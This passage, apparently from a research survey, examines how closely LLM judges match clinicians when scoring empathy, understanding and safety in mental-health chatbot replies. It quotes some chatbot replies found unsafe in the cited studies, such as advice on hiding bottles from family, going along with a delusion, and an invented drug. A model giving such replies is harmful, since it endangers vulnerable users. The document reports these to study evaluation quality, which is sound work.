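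Kamber and colleagues report rank correlations with the experts of 0.72 to 0.86 on the four rated qualities and call the judge a reliable proxy for relative comparisons. But the replies came from only two sources, GPT-5.2 and therapists, and most of that correlation could come from telling the two apart. If the published standard deviations describe the spread across replies, a program that gave every GPT-5.2 reply one score and every therapist reply a lower one would reach about 0.7 to 0.8. The sources were also easy to distinguish. In the larger set that the pairs came from, GPT-5.2's replies averaged 84 words and the therapists' 30, partly because the therapists were speaking in the middle of a conversation.

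### What a developer can do with the scores

The evidence supports using a judge to distinguish systems that differ a lot. If a judge gives one chatbot a much higher average than another for guidance or empathy over hundreds of messages, experts would most likely agree about which is better. If the averages of two good systems differ by a tenth of a point, the judge's ranking means little, because judges score such systems close together near 5.

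Direct comparison avoids bunched scores, and some evidence suggests that it works. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), clinicians and an LLM judge chose between replies from a base model and a specially trained one. Excluding ties, the judge agreed with individual clinicians on overall preference at least as often as the clinicians agreed with each other. On safety, it agreed with individual clinicians less often than they agreed with each other, though its agreement with the majority of clinicians was much higher.

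A fixed cut-off for single replies is much harder to justify. If a service sent every reply with a raw empathy score of at least 4 and held back the rest, the judges' leniency would let through many replies that experts rate at 3. Subtracting the leniency would correct the average, but individual scores would still typically be off by nearly a point in either direction, so the service would send some cold replies and hold back some good ones. The judges' scores could perhaps help decide which replies a person reviews first, provided someone also checks a random sample of the rest.

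Each of these uses needs its own expert scores on replies like those the service produces. The level of agreement among the experts on each quality can then serve as the standard for the judge. Kumar and colleagues warn against relying on accuracy-style measures instead, because the results depend heavily on where the researcher splits the scale. For one question about feeling accepted, the same comparison between an expert and crowdworkers gave results from 45% to 95%, depending on the split.

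### Newer judges

The judges in the two large studies date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger models have replaced them. Researchers have checked some newer judges against clinicians, but mainly on safety. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis, using seven criteria such as whether the reply validates a delusion. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, so a judge with good overall agreement can still agree poorly with the experts on some criteria.

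In *EMPATH*, the judge Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. This standard was easy to meet because the clinicians' preferences matched in 47% of 17 comparisons, no better than chance.

*SAFE-Teen* (November 2026) tested the most recent judges. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 simulated conversations with teenagers, with three clinicians per conversation, and decided which safety criteria applied and whether the chatbot had met them. Where at least two clinicians agreed, Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched them 91% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 89%. Most of those decisions were only about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 where one did and the judge had to rate the chatbot's response, Sonnet's agreement with the majority had an alpha of 0.66, which is respectable but not obviously better than that of the older judges.

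Percentages like 91% can be misleading. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a benchmark for long-term emotional support, a judge gave exactly the same score as human raters to 86.7% of one system's dialogues, yet the weighted kappa was 0.19 because nearly all the dialogues had high ratings.

None of these checks measures how well a current model scores the empathy of a single reply. Testing this would take fairly little work, since both large studies have released their data and a newer judge could score the same replies. But the experts' ratings have been public for some time, so a new model may have been trained on them. A new set of a few hundred replies, each scored by several clinicians, would be a safer test.

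## Why analytical quality is harder to score than warmth

Researchers seem to disagree about whether programs can score "cognitive" qualities. Badawi and colleagues found that LLM judges matched experts best on two cognitive qualities, guidance and informativeness. In August 2026, Jisun found nearly the reverse, with two judges agreeing well about affective empathy but weakly about cognitive empathy.

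The conflict comes mostly from the word "analytical", which covers guidance and informativeness as well as cognitive empathy. A rater can find next steps or facts in a reply without knowing whether they suit the person. To score cognitive empathy, the rater has to decide whether the reply shows an understanding of the person, and no particular wording is enough to show that. Human experts have the same difficulty. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, experts agreed closely about practical advice but reached a median kappa of only 0.29 on interpretations.

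A scorer can judge warmth largely from the reply itself, because phrases like "I'm so sorry" sound kind in most settings. Judging whether the reply shows an accurate understanding of the person requires comparing it with the facts of their life, many of which are not in the message.

### Can the instruments register a difference?

Jisun mainly wanted to study steering, which changes a model's output by altering its internal numbers as it writes. Jisun recorded these numbers in three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B) as each read 100 exchanges with strong interpretations and 100 with none. The difference between the two averages gave a "direction" for cognitive empathy. The same method, applied to emotional reactions, gave a direction for affective empathy. Each model then answered 50 prompts with varying amounts of one direction added to its internal numbers.

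Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and a model from Moonshot AI, scored the replies for cognitive and affective empathy from 1 to 7. The retrained EPITOME classifier also scored them. A finding of no difference means little if the instrument can't detect differences, so each instrument first had to pass an easy test by scoring replies to emotional prompts higher than replies to neutral ones, such as factual questions.

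The table shows Cohen's d, which is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

| Quality and instrument | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective, GPT-4o | 4.16 | 4.26 | 3.65 |
| Affective, Moonshot | 3.19 | 2.98 | 3.26 |
| Affective, classifier | 2.93 | 2.67 | 4.39 |
| Cognitive, GPT-4o | 2.65 | 3.25 | 2.68 |
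| Cognitive, Moonshot | −0.06 | 0.36 | 1.53 |
| Cognitive, classifier | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

All three instruments passed easily on affective empathy, but only GPT-4o passed clearly on cognitive empathy for every model. With more neutral prompts, the classifier's gap on cognitive empathy for Qwen was 0.00. The two judges also agreed more on affective empathy, with alphas of 0.70 to 0.84, than on cognitive empathy, where alpha was 0.44 for Gemma, 0.24 for Llama and −0.02 for Qwen.

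The easy test probably makes the affective scores look more reliable than they are. Replies to factual questions rarely contain any warmth, so two judges can agree about them and still be unable to rank two sympathetic replies. The test is ambiguous for cognitive empathy because the judges' scale ran from no understanding to deep understanding, and a good answer to a factual question shows that its writer understood the question. The Moonshot model may have counted that as cognitive empathy while GPT-4o did not. If so, a clearer rubric could reduce the disagreement.

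### Sixteen pairs with the same warmth

For a harder test, Jisun wrote 16 pairs of replies to emotional prompts. Both replies in a pair opened and closed with the same warm words. In the middle, one named the person's particular experience, while the other acknowledged the problem in general terms. An instrument that measures understanding should score the more specific reply higher.

The classifier did so in 11 of the 16 pairs. The average difference was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 2, which could be due to chance (p = 0.16). In testing, this classifier never assigned the middle level for interpretations, so its scores can show little difference of degree.

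Despite this result, the classifier may still be able to detect understanding. The standardised difference was 0.38, and with 16 pairs a real effect of that size would reach significance only about 30% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take nearly 60 pairs. Only the classifier scored these pairs, so it is unknown whether the LLM judges would have done better.

People also had trouble with similar material. Six unpaid volunteers compared eight pairs of replies built to differ in understanding and eight built to differ in warmth. Leaving out ties, they picked the intended reply in 21 of 47 judgements on understanding and 23 of 42 on warmth, both close to chance. Jisun concludes that the panel was not sensitive enough to assess the steered replies. The pairs may also have been poor, since one person wrote them and decided which reply showed more understanding. If so, that may partly explain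 the classifier's weak result on the 16 pairs.

Steering with the affective direction raised the classifier's affective (warmth) score by 0.29 points out of 2 in Qwen, about a quarter of the gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The score rose by 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. In Llama, the same steering also lowered the cognitive (understanding) score by 0.22.

Nobody has shown that readers would notice the gain. When the volunteers compared eight of Qwen's steered replies with the originals, they chose the original 16 times and the steered version 13 times, and called the two the same 19 times. The panel had failed its calibration check, so these choices neither confirm nor rule out a real change.

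Adding the cognitive direction produced no measurable change in cognitive scores, but the instruments are too coarse for that result to be informative. Removing the direction from Gemma lowered the cognitive score from GPT-4o by 0.40 points, but it also shortened the replies from about 100 words to 66. After adjustment for length and prompt, the drop was 0.13 and no longer distinguishable from zero, so much of the original drop may reflect shorter replies rather than less understanding. The classifier's cognitive score fell by 0.20, and the adjustment barely changed that.

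None of these instruments checks whether a reply's claims are true. In one of the paper's examples, a person writes that their sibling has not spoken to them since an argument, and the reply includes the assurance "it's not your fault", although nothing in the person's message indicates who was at fault.

### Ratings of depth and insight

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StoryMI*, report results that seem to show the opposite, that analytical quality is easier to score than warmth. They had six models write simulated motivational interviewing conversations, playing both therapist and client. Two experts with clinical psychology backgrounds rated 120 of these from 1 to 5. The experts' ratings of depth, defined as psychological insight and understanding, correlated at 0.37 with those of one AI judge, GPT-5-Nano, and at 0.31 with those of another, GLM-5. For empathy, the correlations were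 only 0.01 and 0.03.

The empathy figures probably reflect scores near the top of the scale. On GPT-5-Nano's own conversations, the two judges' empathy scores averaged 4.90 and 4.98, and the experts' averages for the two best models were 4.97 and 4.95. Depth scores had more room to vary, but with a correlation of 0.37, the judge's scores account for only about 14% of the variation in the experts' scores. Some of the rest is due to disagreement among the experts, who agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.51 over all six qualities).

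Meng and colleagues argue that judges can score depth because a reader can observe whether a conversation gets past surface remarks. But a depth score measures the extent of exploration, and a therapist can explore at length while misunderstanding the client.

The team also calculates "reflection depth" with a formula that combines similarity to the client's statement with the amount of new content. Llama 3.1 scored second to last, at 46%, although experts gave its conversations the highest depth ratings. The model asked about ten questions for every reflection, so the depth apparently came from its questions. The formula also has no term for accuracy, so a wrong guess on the right topic can score as high as a correct one.

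LLM judges can give high scores for understanding even when the writer had little information about the person. In *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 wrote speeches in which a doctor gives a patient a diagnosis. LLM judges scored cognitive empathy at about 2.8 to 3.0 out of 3 for every group of patients. A 3 requires the speech to reflect the person's situation "with insight and precision", but the imaginary patients never speak, and the prompt gives only their age, gender, region, education, diagnosis and outlook. When GPT-4o judges applied another benchmark's rubric for recognising unstated emotions, both models averaged about 1.1 out of 3.

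Clinicians record their analysis of a person in a case formulation, which explains what led to the problem and what keeps it going. In *InsightFlow* (2026), the small model Llama 3 8B produced formulation graphs from therapy transcripts, which differed from clinicians' graphs about as much as clinicians' graphs differed from one another. The model also included links that the clinicians had left out, and experts judged these plausible. But a transcript may not show whether a plausible link is true of that person. The graphs also did not show the order of events, which clinicians often use to work out what caused what.

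An automatic judge can detect the parts of a formulation in a text and still disagree with experts about the formulation's value. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), models wrote short fictional cases of post-traumatic stress disorder. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored coverage of the person's coping strategies at 0.91 when the model had a full cognitive formulation and 0.49 when it had only a bare prompt. But on clarity, the judge slightly favoured cases written without a formulation, while two experts strongly favoured those written with one.

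Scoring depth and evidence separately is a useful precaution, because a single insight score merges the two. Experts did this in *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025), which compares human and model interpretations of qualitative data. They called Claude 4 Opus's categories "merely descriptive", a fault of depth, and some of its quotations "more rhetorical than empirical", a fault of evidence.

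### When the right reply is not the warm one

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) compared how closely three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, agreed when scoring four models' replies in two kinds of therapy. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for trauma, the client describes the memory in detail and stays with the distress, so calming them too early undermines the treatment. In the cognitive behavioural exercises, the models had to challenge an unhelpful thought and write a balanced alternative. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters.

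| Task | Quality | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Acknowledges distress | 0.87 |
| Exposure | Follows the treatment protocol | 0.61 |
| Exposure | Is therapeutically appropriate | 0.27 |
| Exposure | Avoids false reassurance | 0.00 |
| Exposure | All six qualities | 0.51 |
| Cognitive behavioural | Completes both parts | 0.84 |
| Cognitive behavioural | Is clinically accurate | 0.79 |
| Cognitive behavioural | All six qualities | 0.70 |

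In one exposure scenario, a client recalls being held hostage and reaches the moment when "we hear sirens". The reference reply, "How does the gunman react?", keeps the client in the memory. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's reply is caring and detailed, but it treats the emergency as if it were happening now, suggesting a slow, deep breath and telling the client to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

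All three judges had the clinical scenario and a reference reply, but Opus's scores for appropriateness averaged 0.52 out of 1 and GPT-5.4's averaged 0.90. In 396 cases, Opus rejected a reply that GPT-5.4 accepted. After reviewing the disagreements, BN and colleagues concluded that Opus took the exposure therapy into account, while GPT-5.4 rated surface warmth as if this were an ordinary supportive conversation. Opus was also the strictest judge overall, so severity may explain some of the gap. No clinicians scored the replies, so the study can't establish which judge was closer to expert opinion.

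The higher agreement on the cognitive behavioural exercises fits the distinction between visible features and understanding. Anyone can check whether a reply contains both parts. Many of the failures on clinical accuracy were probably easy to spot too, although it sounds harder to judge. GPT-OSS-20B, the model that lost most on it, sometimes stopped mid-sentence or left out the alternative thought.

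Diagnosis is a different task from support, but the conclusion the reasoning reaches can be checked against the patient's record. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) built simulated patients from 1,193 anonymised psychiatric records and had models and clinicians interview and diagnose them. One set of scores compares the results with the record. The other set comes from small language models trained on experts' preferences, which rate qualities such as diagnostic rigour from 1 to 5.

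The open model QwQ-32B scored 3.14 for rigour, above the human experts' 2.54. But on a measure of how high they ranked the correct disorder, the model scored 26% and the experts 83%. Across the eleven models in the main results, the two measures correlate at only about 0.27. The rigour evaluator agreed closely with experts in testing, with a weighted kappa of 0.97, but Yang and colleagues tested it on 40 samples that three experts had all scored the same, which leaves out the debatable ones.

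In one example, a patient reports anxiety and sometimes hearing strange sounds. GPT-5.5 responds with a question about whether the sounds are like whispering in the ear or come from outside. Qwen3-14B responds that this sounds frightening, with sympathy and an invitation to say more. The evaluators gave GPT-5.5 a 1 for empathy and a 4 for professional interviewing, and gave Qwen3-14B a 4 for empathy and a 1 for interviewing. GPT-5.5 recovered 90% of the relevant information in the record, and Qwen3-14B recovered 7.5%. An evaluator with a separate item for clinical questioning can therefore detect some analytical skill, at least when the reply shows it in a question.

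### A fluent, specific and wrong reply

Suppose someone writes: "I got the promotion I'd wanted for three years, and I've cried in the car every morning since. My manager says everyone wobbles at first. I keep rereading my old team's group chat."

One reply reads: "Crying every morning after finally getting what you worked for must be bewildering. It sounds as if part of you doubts that you earned it and is waiting to be found out. Rereading the old chat may take you back to a time when you felt capable. Could you write down three things you did that won you this job?"

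In fact, the writer does not doubt their own ability. They now manage the old team, and they know that two people in that chat will lose their jobs next month. Listing the achievements that put them in this position could make them feel worse.

The reply would probably still score well. "Must be bewildering" is a strong interpretation under EPITOME. The details about the crying and the chat should earn a high specificity score under CounselBench, and the written exercise should earn a high guidance score under MentalBench. Under the rubric in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), the judge decides which reply "better conveys a deep understanding of the user's inner feelings through language", and a mistaken reply can do that just as well as a correct one.

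A more careful reply might be: "You wanted this for three years, and now you cry before work. I can't tell yet whether it's the new job or something about the old team. What goes through your mind when you read the chat?" This reply contains no mistake, and its question would earn credit under EPITOME. But a rater looking for insight or next steps would probably score it lower than the incorrect reply.

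Splitting the wrong reply into separate claims shows where a judge could find the error.

| Claim in the reply | Support in the message | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The person cries every morning | Stated | The message |
| They doubt that they earned the job | None | Earlier messages, or asking them |
| The chat recalls a time when they felt capable | None | Asking them |
| Listing achievements would help | Only if the doubt is real | Asking them, then seeing whether it helps |

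The judge needs different information depending on where the missing fact is. If the message had included "I know I'm good at this job", the judge could catch the error by comparing each claim in the reply with the message. If the person had mentioned the job cuts two messages earlier, the judge would need the whole conversation. If the person had never mentioned the cuts, neither the judge nor a clinician reading the same text could know that the reply was wrong. In that case, a rater can only mark the claim as unsupported and give credit for tentative wording or a good question.

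General clinical knowledge, such as findings from meta-analyses, can show which explanations are common but not which one fits a particular person. Yokotani, Jikihara and Koiwa (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs Based on Meta-Analysis Papers Improve the Quality of Case Formulation*, gave a language model a map of such findings to improve its formulations. In the promotion example, the wrong reply is convincing partly because self-doubt is a common reaction to promotion.

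Researchers can give the judge the missing facts. Simulated clients usually come with a written background, and those built by Meng and colleagues each have a story of about 200 words. The six qualities in that study don't include accuracy against the story, but a researcher could add it. The exposure therapy results suggest that supplying the context is not enough, so the rubric should also require the judge to check each inference against that context.

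A simple test would be to have a judge score the same reply twice, first with only the message and then with the fact about the job cuts added. The score for understanding should fall the second time. If it doesn't, the judge is probably scoring how understanding the reply sounds. The test doesn't require clinicians to rate the replies, but it does require cases where the added fact clearly contradicts the reply's interpretation.

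## Unsafe advice, harmful tone and errors that judges miss

A reply can score well for empathy and still be dangerous. Raters count validation as part of empathy, and a writer can validate a harmful plan as warmly as a painful feeling.

### Equal empathy, unequal safety

*The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (Lalwani and Salam, 2026) tested six models on 80 generated messages in which people describe an unhealthy habit and ask for help with it. In one message, a person drinks alone in the garage and wants to hide the bottles from their family. The models answered under three conditions: no special instructions, instructions to be supportive and friendly, and instructions to validate feelings strongly in very warm language. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 2.

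| Quality | No instructions | Supportive | Strongly validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic understanding | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Constructive support | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| Ethical safety | 1.44 | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| Referral to human help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |

Replies under the two warmer sets of instructions got almost the same empathy scores, but those under the second set were much less safe. Several models told the drinker to use public recycling bins late at night or smash the glass under a towel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 stayed safe under all three conditions, so replies can be both warm and safe, but the empathy score doesn't distinguish them from warm replies that are unsafe.

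An overall score can hide a change in safety too. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, compared three OpenAI models in 14 emotionally difficult conversations. From GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini, crisis detection rose from 8.41 to 9.20 out of 10, while the safety of advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. Empathy (8.73 to 8.83) and the weighted total (9.07 to 9.20) barely changed. The only scorer was an automated commercial judge, so the size of these changes is uncertain, but in any weighted total a gain on one kind of safety can offset a loss on another.

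The obvious remedy is to score safety separately, but this works only if the judge can recognise harm. GPT-4o did this fairly well in Lalwani and Salam's study, where its agreement with the two researchers' own ratings was above a kappa of 0.65 on every quality. But the cases were clear-cut in a way that ordinary support replies rarely are, because each message contained a request that a safe assistant should not simply grant, and the judge's prompt required a safety score of 0 for any specific tip that could make harm easier.

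### Nine judges with the experts' rubric

Li and colleagues ran a harder test on CounselBench, where five professionals had scored each answer. They had nine LLM judges, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, score the same answers using the same rubric. The table shows the lowest and highest average scores.

| Quality and source | Experts | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency (1–4), models | 3.52 to 3.70 | 3.76 to 4.00 |
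| Factual consistency (1–4), therapists | 2.92 | 3.60 to 3.99 |
| Toxicity (1–5), models | 1.36 to 1.78 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity (1–5), therapists | 2.56 | 1.00 to 1.05 |
| Flagged for medical advice, models | 7% to 14% | 0% to 5% |
| Flagged for medical advice, therapists | 17% | 0% to 7% |

The judges were lenient about safety in MentalAlign-70k too, but here their toxicity scores carry almost no information because all nine judges gave every model an average of 1.00, the lowest possible score.

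The wording of the judges' prompt probably explains part of this. Li and colleagues define toxicity broadly, to include dismissive, stigmatising and ethically problematic language, but the prompt asks only "Is the response toxic?" A judge that uses the everyday sense of the word will look for insults, but these answers seldom contain them, and the harm is usually subtler. In one case, a teenage girl writes that she is trying to throw up so she won't be fat, and asks whether her feelings are normal. Llama 3.3 praises her courage and gives her helpline numbers, but also tells her that her feelings and behaviour are "not normal or healthy". One expert thought the reply was great apart from that phrase, and another noted that such language can feel highly invalidating.

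The judges also had to copy out any sentence that was toxic, incorrect or medical advice. Li and colleagues compared these sentences with the ones that at least two experts had flagged. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Fault and source | Sentences flagged by two or more experts | Found by the median judge | Found by the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, models | 29 | 0 | 1 |
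| Toxic, therapists | 82 | 0 | 2 |
| Incorrect, models | 27 | 0 | 8 |
| Incorrect, therapists | 75 | 6 | 46 |
| Medical advice, models | 35 | 6 | 8 |
| Medical advice, therapists | 26 | 4 | 9 |

GPT-5 found the eight incorrect sentences in model replies, and no other judge found more than one. Gemini 1.5 Pro found 46 of the therapists' 75 incorrect sentences but none of the models' 27. Gemini may be biased towards machine-written text, or the therapists' errors may have been easier to spot.

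These counts are small, and there is no fair human score to compare them with. The list was built from the experts' own flags, so checking the experts against it would inflate their scores. A better comparison would build the list from four experts' flags and measure how much of it the fifth expert found. The published percentages also ignore false alarms, so a judge that copied out whole replies would get a perfect score. Even so, a judge that finds none of 29 toxic sentences is not screening for tone.

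### Did the judges rank the systems wrongly?

Li and colleagues also conclude that the judges' rankings "diverged sharply" from the experts', but their main evidence for this is weak. Experts put Gemini 1.5 Pro last among the three models for overall quality, while all nine judges put it above GPT-4. However, the experts' averages were 3.26 for Gemini and 3.28 for GPT-4, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.72), so the judges did not reverse a clear expert preference. All nine also agreed with the experts that Llama 3.3 was best.

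On empathy, the experts clearly preferred GPT-4, by 3.37 to 2.76. Eight of the nine judges agreed on the order, although some separated the two by only a few hundredths of a point. The ninth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, ranked its own replies above GPT-4's.

The scores for the human therapists provide better evidence of misranking. Experts rated the therapists 0.68 points below GPT-4 for overall quality, but four judges rated them above GPT-4 and a fifth gave the two the same average. One of those four was GPT-5, which Li and colleagues single out as the judge closest to the experts' preferences. Its scores were the closest to the experts' in level, and it ranked all four sources in the same order as the experts for empathy, but it ranked GPT-4 last for overall quality.

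The main problems with these judges are therefore that they score too leniently and miss faults. A developer could have used any of them to identify Llama 3.3 as the best of the four sources, but would have learned almost nothing about which sentences in its replies might be problematic.

### Questions written to provoke faults

For the second part of CounselBench, ten of the professionals each wrote 12 questions, two to draw out each of six faults: recommending a specific medication, suggesting a therapy technique, speculating about symptoms, being judgmental, being apathetic and making unsupported assumptions. Nine models answered all 120 questions, giving 1,080 replies. Five other practitioners decided whether each reply contained the fault its question targeted.

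The faults varied by model. GPT-5 suggested therapy techniques in 85% of the relevant replies and specific medication in 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo was apathetic in 70%. Not everyone would call all of these faults, since suggesting a technique could earn marks for guidance under MentalBench.

Eight LLM judges received a description of the fault and a worked example, and then answered yes, no or not sure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best by F1, with a score of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.70. Unlike accuracy, F1 ignores the sound replies that a judge correctly passes:

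F1 = 2 × faults caught / (2 × faults caught + faults missed + false alarms)

Suppose 30 of 100 replies are faulty. These three judges show how the two measures come apart.

| Judge | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "fine" | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Catches half the faults | 15 | 15 | 15 | 70% | 0.50 |
| Always answers "faulty" | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30% | 0.46 |

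The first judge is right 70% of the time but finds none of the problems. The second has the same accuracy and F1 as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is somewhat useful, but half of its flags are wrong, and its F1 is only slightly higher than that of a judge that flags every reply.

In the real set, about 26% of the replies were faulty, so a judge that labelled every reply "not faulty" would have been about 74% accurate. None of the eight judges beat that. Labelling every reply "faulty" would have given an F1 of about 0.42, which is higher than the scores of GPT-4 (0.35) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.41). F1 can also make a judge look better than it is when most replies are faulty. If 90 of 100 replies were faulty, labelling them all "faulty" would score 0.95.

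The judges no longer missed nearly every fault, and they may have become too strict on some. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 check replies to the same 120 questions. The table shows averages across the nine models.

| Fault | Share of replies, experts | Share of replies, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific medication | 7% | 49% |
| Therapy technique | 43% | 47% |
| Speculation about symptoms | 39% | 73% |
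| Judgmental | 13% | 12% |
| Apathetic | 26% | 28% |
| Unsupported assumptions | 31% | 49% |

GPT-4.1's figures are averages over three rounds of generated replies, so they can be used to compare rates but not individual verdicts. The gap on medication is still very large, possibly because GPT-4.1 counted any mention of a drug as a recommendation.

Some of the disagreement may come from the experts, since clinicians differ on high-risk replies even when they score them carefully. Only one practitioner labelled each reply, so there is no way to tell how often another expert would have agreed with the judge.

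### Better agreement on psychosis

Judges did much better in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the 2026 study of replies to users with signs of psychosis. The researchers turned 16 published case descriptions of people with delusions or hallucinations into first-person messages and collected replies from four models. In one message, a person says that green shadows are trying to kill them and take their powers. Llama 3.1's reply suggests creating "a protective barrier", physical or metaphysical.

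Three psychologists and two psychiatrists helped shape the study's seven yes-or-no criteria. Two raters then applied all seven to the 64 replies, making 448 judgements each. Their kappa was 0.80 before they settled their disagreements by discussion. Neither rater had clinical training, so the labels are not a clinicians' consensus.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three judges, had a kappa of 0.75 against the agreed labels. A majority vote of all three reached 0.74. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right 97% of the time. The panel did not beat Gemini, which suggests that the judges shared some errors or that the two weaker judges sometimes outvoted Gemini when it was right.

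For a rough comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy and F1 on CounselBench's adversarial set imply a kappa of about 0.3. The comparison favours the judges of the psychosis replies, partly because the researchers had refined the criteria on three practice messages, rewording any criterion on which raters agreed poorly. The final labels for those replies also came from two people who had discussed their disagreements. Each CounselBench label came from one of five practitioners, so the labels include more personal variation.

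Agreement also doesn't show that the criteria are right. One criterion counts any challenge to the delusion as a fault, because a challenge may push the person to defend the belief. But the researchers cite clinical guidance that encourages people to re-evaluate their beliefs and consider other explanations. A reply that gently asks what else the shadows might be could follow that guidance and still fail the criterion.

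### Narrow criteria and yes-or-no answers

CounselBench shows that replacing scores with yes-or-no questions is not enough to make judges agree with experts. Its medical advice item was already a yes-or-no question, and the judges flagged far fewer replies than the experts did. The adversarial set used yes-or-no questions throughout.

The subject of the question seems to matter more. In the psychosis replies, the panel's kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help but 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion, although both questions have the same two possible answers. The judge only has to look for a referral to answer the first question, but for the second it has to decide whether a sympathetic reply has begun to go along with the delusion.

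Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, offer some evidence that narrower questions help even when a model answers on a scale. They tested ways to detect fabrications in mental health chatbots' replies, such as an invented drug called "Anxiolyze-500". A model rated each reply on scales with several levels. Its rating of whether the reply contained made-up names or entities, used alone, gave an F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.48 for its direct rating of whether the reply contained a fabrication. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 comparison of rating scales, judges and people agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5, which also gives no reason to abandon scales.

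The suicide-risk form described earlier combines both approaches. The judge now answers up to 35 narrow questions one at a time, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious faults (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026). *VERA-MH* reports that this made clinicians more consistent with one another and with the judge. But the revision also narrowed and reordered the questions, so the separate effect of yes-or-no answers is unknown. The format does let a developer see which question a reply failed.

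Judges can agree well with clinicians on such a form and still miss serious risks. Bentley and colleagues tested four judges on the earlier version and found an alpha of 0.77 to 0.82 with the clinicians' consensus. But when clinicians rated the potential for harm as high, the judges did so only 77% to 85% of the time.

Researchers could separate the effects of question breadth and answer format by having the same experts and judges score one set of replies with both broad and narrow questions, answering each once on a scale and once with yes or no. For now, the evidence favours narrow questions about things a reader can point to in the text, but it is much weaker on whether to answer them with a number or with yes or no.

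### When faults are rare

Most replies outside an adversarial test are sound, so every detector looks worse in use than in such a test. In Hussain and colleagues' main dataset, only 87 of 4,418 replies (2%) contained a fabrication. GPT-5 as a judge was 94% accurate, but it caught only 15% of the fabrications and its F1 was 0.15. A judge that never flagged a reply would have been 98% accurate on the full dataset.

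The researchers' own method did better. A language model rates each reply on a series of narrow features, and a small trained classifier combines the ratings. The method caught 67% of the fabrications, and 77% of its alarms were correct, for an F1 of 0.72. Its reported accuracy of 75% fits those figures only if about half the test replies were faulty, which implies a false alarm on roughly one sound reply in five.

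At the real rate of 2%, 1,000 replies would include 20 fabrications. The classifier would catch about 13 of them and also flag about 200 sound replies, so only 6% of the flagged replies would contain fabrications. That is too few to justify blocking flagged replies automatically, but the classifier could still help a human reviewer. The reviewer would find 13 fabrications by reading the 213 flagged replies, but would have to read about 670 randomly chosen replies to find as many.

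## Scoring whole conversations with simulated clients

A judge given only one reply can't detect whether the supporter has already offered the same reassurance four times. Detecting such repetition requires whole conversations, and collecting them from people in distress using untested chatbots would be slow and risky. Many researchers therefore use a simulated client, a language model instructed to play a person with a problem. A second model acts as the supporter, and a judge scores the transcript.

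### How a simulated session works

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) gives the client model a detailed profile, including a four-paragraph life story that leads up to the reason for seeking help. The client opens with "Hello", and the two models exchange 20 turns, which took about 20 minutes when people played the clients. The judge model reads the whole transcript and scores five areas from 1 to 6: clinical accuracy, ethical conduct, response to what the client says, the therapeutic relationship, and faults typical of AI, such as wordiness. The benchmark has 50 fixed profiles but no fixed conversations, so every chatbot is tested with the same clients, but nobody can train it on the exact test.

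*ESC-Judge* (Madani and Srihari, 2025) compares chatbots in pairs. The two chatbots talk separately to the same simulated client, and a judge picks the better transcript on each of nine skills. The skills come from the psychologist Clara Hill's model of helping, which has three stages, moving from exploring the problem to insight and then to action. The judge compares each pair of transcripts twice, with the order swapped, and the result counts as a tie if the winner changes. A chatbot gets 1 for a win and ½ for a tie, and it wins a stage if its average over that stage's skills and the clients is above ½.

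When two language models talk to each other, they often repeat thanks and goodbyes instead of ending the conversation, so Madani and Srihari cap sessions at 20 turns and use a small classifier to detect the ending. The classifier misses about 30% of endings.

### Faults that build up over several turns

In one ESC-Judge transcript, the client is struggling to combine a PhD with family life. An agent with no special instructions replies with a numbered list of tips on planning, boundaries and self-care. The client thanks it and begins to raise a difficulty ("It's just that sometimes"). The agent responds with a second list, on mindfulness, smaller steps, exercise and relaxation. Either list might score well for guidance, but together they show that the agent isn't following up on what the client says.

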